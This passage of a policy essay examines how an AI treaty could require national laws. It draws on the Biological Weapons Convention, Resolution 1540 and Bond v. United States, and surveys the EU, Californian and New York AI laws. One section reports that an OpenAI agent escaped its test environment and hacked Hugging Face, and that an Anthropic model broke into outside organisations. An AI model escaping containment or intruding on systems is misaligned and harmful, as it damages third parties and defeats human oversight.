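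Lawmakers would still have to set monitoring rules, grant powers to investigate, protect whistleblowers and require developers to share evidence of danger. Governments would also have to report to the UN Security Council anyone they suspected of building a highly dangerous system.

### Safety institutes and trade penalties

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025 that relies more on supervision. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A public institute generally needs legal power to halt a private company's work, so each country with such developers would probably have to pass a law.

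In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a plan that would give states a commercial reason to pass laws. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies or projects. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to them. A government with weak laws would then face complaints from its own exporters, a pressure Article IV has never created.

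One of the plan's models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the same body as a way to align national AI rules, such as identity checks on cloud computing customers, without a formal treaty. It also compares developers who might split a training run among several cloud providers to criminals who split a payment to stay below a reporting threshold.

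### Do any proposals name Article IV or Resolution 1540?

None of these drafts and plans names Article IV or Resolution 1540 as its model for national AI law. A less prominent proposal may do so, but writers who compare AI with older treaties mostly choose other ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical treaties the strongest precedents for enforceable commitments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes national law one of its four main steps, alongside an international agency, an agreement on chips and an American-led partnership, but its models are nuclear too.

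This neglect is a little surprising. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars see the prominent role of non-state actors as one limit of the nuclear comparison, and Article IV and Resolution 1540 both require governments to control such actors.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares nuclear, chemical, biological and export control agreements to find lessons for AI. It notes that the BWC requires countries to pass national laws but has no formal verification. Its general lessons for AI include robust verification and effective enforcement, so it uses the BWC more as an example of what a treaty can lack than as a model for national legislation.

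Applying Resolution 1540 to AI could mean using existing weapons laws against someone who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. That would need no new resolution, because the current one covers manufacture, attempts and assistance by non-state actors, whatever tools they use. Using the resolution as a model for AI law would go much further, because the Security Council would order every state, including those that had refused to join an AI treaty, to pass laws governing AI systems themselves.

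The two full drafts give the Council a smaller role. Under Miotti's draft, states report suspects to the Council, and MIRI's lists an appeal to the Council among the steps to try before using force. Neither draft would have the Council write general rules for national law.

The convention and the two drafts compare as follows:

| | Council of Europe convention | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
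| What states must ban | Nothing outright; they must assess whether certain uses need a ban | Developing superintelligence, training above the thresholds, prohibited research | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, human-level AI, superintelligence |
| Criminal law | Not expressly required | Deterrent penalties for restricted research, with statutes as necessary; not expressly criminal | Not expressly required |
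| Domestic agency | Independent oversight mechanism | Agency for research restrictions | None named |
| Reporting | Measures taken, within two years and then periodically | Training runs above 10²² FLOP in advance; chip register at least every 90 days | Large concentrations of chips; suspected dangerous development |
| What follows failure | Consultation and recommendations | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions; force as a last resort against superintelligence development | Negotiation or other peaceful settlement |

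## Would the same duty work for AI?

A treaty that restrained only governments would not cover the companies that do most frontier AI work. A duty like the one in Article IV would reach those companies through national enforcement. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019) finds the idea of national enforcement in the BWC only in the word "prevent".

International bodies could hardly enforce an AI treaty's rules themselves. Even the IAEA, whose inspectors have powers that nobody has under the BWC, can only report what it finds. The Security Council may then impose sanctions, but, as *Governing dual-use technologies* points out, each member state has to carry them out. A national regulator can refuse a licence, search a building or take a company to court.

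The duty would also let each country use the institutions it already has. In the EU, member states and the European Commission share enforcement of the AI Act, which Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. California relies on its emergency services office and its attorney general, and New York is setting up an office inside its financial regulator. A treaty that prescribed one kind of agency would force some of these governments to set up new ones.

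### Governments that break their own treaty

A government can pass every law a treaty requires and still break the treaty. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the BWC and was one of its three depositaries, yet it ran an offensive weapons programme from 1975, the year the treaty took effect, until 1991. UNIDIR describes large field trials, industrial production and stockpiles. Russia acknowledged the breach in its 1992 confidence-building forms.

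Other governments had suspected the Soviet Union of making biological weapons before defectors exposed the programme. When anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Moscow blamed infected meat, while Britain and the United States alleged a leak from a weapons facility. Nobody took the case to the Security Council, probably because the Soviet Union had a veto there. A Soviet criminal law against biological weapons would have made little difference, since the officials enforcing it would have worked for the government that was making them.

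As is often argued, national laws are meant for private offenders, and catching governments is a separate job. But the BWC's negotiators also relied on Article IV to help make up for the lack of normal verification. Britain thought such verification was impossible for a biological ban, and UNIDIR counts Article IV among four "functional substitutes" for it that survived in the final text. The Soviet programme shows that Article IV was a poor substitute.

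An AI treaty would therefore need its own checks on governments, and these might be easier to design than checks for biological weapons. Inspectors cannot account for living organisms as they do for uranium, because organisms reproduce. Chips do not, and a large cluster of them needs a building and a lot of electricity. But this advantage ends once training is over, because a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

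### Uneven laws and companies that move

The phrase "any necessary measures" left BWC parties with very different laws. Giordano (2025) argues in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* that uneven compliance with Resolution 1540 creates "fault lines" in oversight. AI developers would have a strong commercial reason to look for such gaps, and could train a model in a country with lax laws while keeping their staff and customers elsewhere.

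Tying rules to a market partly solves the problem of companies moving to countries with lax laws. The EU AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and The Next Web expects it to regulate mostly non-European companies. A company that moved would still have to comply if it wanted European customers. But a developer that sold nothing and kept its model in-house could avoid this pressure, and a treaty on superintelligence would most need to reach that kind of developer.

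Legislatures also copy each other without a treaty, but they do not always copy the stricter rule. In March 2026 New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the change narrowed the group of "large frontier developers" with extra duties by defining them by revenue instead of computing power. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could now train a very large model without taking on those duties. A treaty that set minimum requirements would limit how far legislatures could weaken their laws in this way.

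### Thresholds that go out of date

Statutes take years to pass, while training methods change within months. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* already lists that figure as under review. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained below any compute cap.

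James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, takes this as a reason to wait. The Missile Technology Control Regime could set limits on payload and range, but Lewis thinks nobody understands AI well enough to write thresholds that last. He considers calls for a new international agreement premature and would rather amend existing non-proliferation agreements.

According to Giordano, the BWC has survived fifty years of new science partly because its test of purpose is broad. That test would not work well for AI, because the developer of almost any large model can name a peaceful purpose for it, usually truthfully.

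A more promising answer is a statute that lets a national regulator update the threshold, which MIRI's movable thresholds would probably require. California has taken a small step in this direction by requiring a state department to begin yearly reviews of the definition of "frontier model" by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, although a review does not by itself change the law. Delegation has a drawback in criminal cases, because people need to know in advance what the law forbids. A regulator that lowered the limit could order an ongoing training run to stop, but could not fairly prosecute anyone for having started it before the change.

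### States that cannot legislate quickly

Some countries have been party to the chemical weapons treaty for decades without reporting any law to carry it out, and an AI statute would be harder for a small ministry to draft. Such gaps matter less for AI than for biology, because a laboratory almost anywhere can grow a pathogen, while relatively few countries host the large chip clusters that frontier training needs. The treaty could require those countries to pass detailed licensing laws first. Lewis argues that every additional participant makes agreement harder, which is another reason to begin with a small group.

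Countries without clusters would still need a short statute in advance, forbidding anyone to build or run one above a set size without permission. Finke cites a frontier data centre that took around four months to build, less time than many parliaments would need to pass a technical law. The short statute would be much easier to draft than a full licensing system.

### *Bond v. United States*

In the United States, a law that implements a treaty must also respect the division of power between Congress and the states. The Supreme Court considered this issue in 2014, in a case about the Chemical Weapons Convention.

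Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant. She repeatedly put a toxic chemical on the woman's mailbox, front door knob and car door handles (Congressional Research Service, 2014). The woman suffered a minor burn, which she treated with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which outlaws possessing or using toxic chemicals except for peaceful purposes. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal.

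She argued that her chemicals were not "chemical weapons" under the statute. If they were, she said, the statute exceeded Congress's powers and intruded on those of the states. According to Marquette University Law School, with this second argument she asked the Court to overrule *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 decision that federalism does not limit treaties or the laws that implement them.

All nine justices ruled for Bond. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the majority found no clear indication that Congress meant the Act to cover a "purely local" assault. The majority left *Missouri v. Holland* standing. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito would have gone further and held that Congress had no power to punish what she did. Section 229 still counts toward the X that the United States gets for chemical weapons in its 1540 matrix, and the matrix does not show that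 the Court has narrowed the law.

For an AI treaty, the case mainly warns against copying broad treaty language into a statute. If Congress banned anything that advances superintelligence, courts would probably read the ban narrowly once a prosecutor used it against a student with a few chips. Congress would do better to specify the prohibited conduct and the amount of computing involved, and to state that it intends the law to cover private developers even where state law also applies.

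Congress could also rely on its power over interstate and foreign commerce. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* notes that the government gave up that argument in Bond's case. The argument would be much stronger for AI, since developers buy chips from abroad and sell their services nationwide. But the same article says the Senate takes great care not to accept treaty duties that intrude on the states' traditional authority. The Senate might therefore attach a reservation to an AI treaty. Banning the publication of AI research, as MIRI's draft would require, also raises a free speech question that neither point would settle.

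### An illustrative survey of AI laws

The table below tries VERTIC's survey method on AI, as of early December 2026. It is an illustration, not a legal audit. Its eight measures are a simplified version of what an AI treaty might require, and it counts only AI-specific rules, except where marked.

| Measure | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | US federal law |
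|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above a threshold | None; 10²⁵ FLOP triggers extra duties | None | None | None |
| Criminal penalty | None; fines up to 3% of yearly sales | None; civil penalties up to $1 million per violation | None; civil penalties | None |
| Reach over nationals abroad | Partial: foreign companies supplying the EU | None based on nationality | None based on nationality | None |
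| Licensing | None; companies notify the Commission of models with systemic risk | None | None; large developers register | None |
| Competent authority | AI Office; national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | None with binding powers over frontier AI |
| Incident reporting | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Within 72 hours | None |
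| Whistleblower protection | Yes, under general EU rules | Yes | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |
| Power to halt training | None; the Commission can request a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | None | None |

None of these laws bans a training run because of its size, makes a training run a crime, or lets an official stop one. The closest provision is Article 93 of the EU AI Act, but it concerns models on the market. Fisher Phillips notes that California's SB 53, a transparency law, has no "kill switch" requirement or fixed testing regime and instead has developers publish their own accounts of how they handle risk. If the EU and the United States joined a treaty like MIRI's, both would have to write new laws to enact its central prohibitions.

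New York's new office has more authority to develop the rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can make regulations, and Davis Polk adds that it may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports.

The United States has hardly any federal AI rules that a treaty could accept as compliance. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but none has become law. The lack of federal rules is the most serious gap in the table because the federal government would be the party to any treaty. It could cite state laws as part of its compliance, but those laws are not secure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order by President Trump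 aimed at limiting state AI regulation.

### Does the EU Act cover testing inside laboratories?

A filled cell can also hide a dispute about what a law covers. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. The EU column has an entry for incident reporting, yet Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, told The Next Web that "we learned of" the OpenAI case "from a corporate blog".

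The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) believe the EU AI Act's research exemption covers testing.

Two provisions support the lawyers' view. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service.

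Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads the research exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly. The word "sole" rules out a model that also has a commercial purpose, and a recital in the Act's preamble distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. Pistillo also draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, which limits "scientific" research to small quantities under controlled conditions. By that comparison, a test from which an agent could reach the internet would be unlikely to qualify.

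The exemption in Article 2(8) is harder to overcome, because these incidents happened during tests. Pistillo argues that a company puts a system into service when it begins to use it internally, which would end the exemption. But the definition refers to a company's own use "in the Union", and a test in California may not qualify. Recital 97 in the preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is little help, because it exempts some models used only for internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

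The Commission may have a better argument under the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. Pistillo notes that this duty covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still have to show that the Act applied to the models involved.

California's SB 53 provides for large developers to submit confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An AI treaty should also state explicitly that the national laws it requires must cover training, testing and internal use. Otherwise, governments could adopt laws that apply only once a product goes on sale.

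### What an AI clause should contain

Judging by the BWC's record, an AI treaty should probably keep the open duty to take "any necessary measures" and add a list of specific measures that every party must adopt. Giordano proposes similar benchmarks for the BWC, on matters such as laboratory licensing and enforcement. A list gives governments less freedom to decide how to comply, and federal countries may be reluctant to promise laws that their constitutions leave to states or provinces. Governments may also treat the list as all they have to do, so the open duty should stay.

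A deadline would address delays like the fifteen years that the United States took to pass its biological weapons statute. It would also slow participation. Governments cannot guarantee that a parliament will vote on time, so cautious ones would wait to ratify until their law had passed. That may be acceptable if the countries with the largest computing clusters are among the first to join.

Requiring states to report their national laws would intrude very little, since most statutes are already public. The burden would fall on small ministries, many of which struggle with existing reporting forms. Defence ministries and companies with trade secrets would put up more resistance to reports about chip clusters or security incidents.

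Someone also has to read the reports and have the authority to judge a law inadequate. BWC parties have tried voluntary reviews. France hosted a peer review of its national measures in 2013, and in 2016 Canada, Chile, Ghana, Mexico and the United States proposed an exercise in which they exchanged forms and visited each other's capitals to discuss their laws. UNIDIR sees much to learn from such efforts but doubts that they would build confidence across all the treaty's parties. Governments with weak laws have little reason to volunteer. Compulsory review would cover them if they joined, but some might stay out to avoid a public verdict on their laws.

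Legal assistance is the only item on this list that should attract participants. Donors have to pay for it, and recipients lose some independence if they adopt a model law that richer countries wrote. Giordano would pair benchmarks with help for states that lack resources, which seems fairer than setting a deadline that some of them cannot meet.

Separate verification of governments would reduce their sovereignty the most. *Governing dual-use technologies* reports that the United States rejected a proposed BWC verification method over concerns about proprietary information, and AI companies also have valuable secrets in their models and training methods. Finke observes that states accepted nuclear inspections because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war, and warns that they are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. Finke proposes a right to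 withdraw at four months' notice as a safeguard. This would make inspections easier to accept, but a government that expected to be caught could withdraw first.
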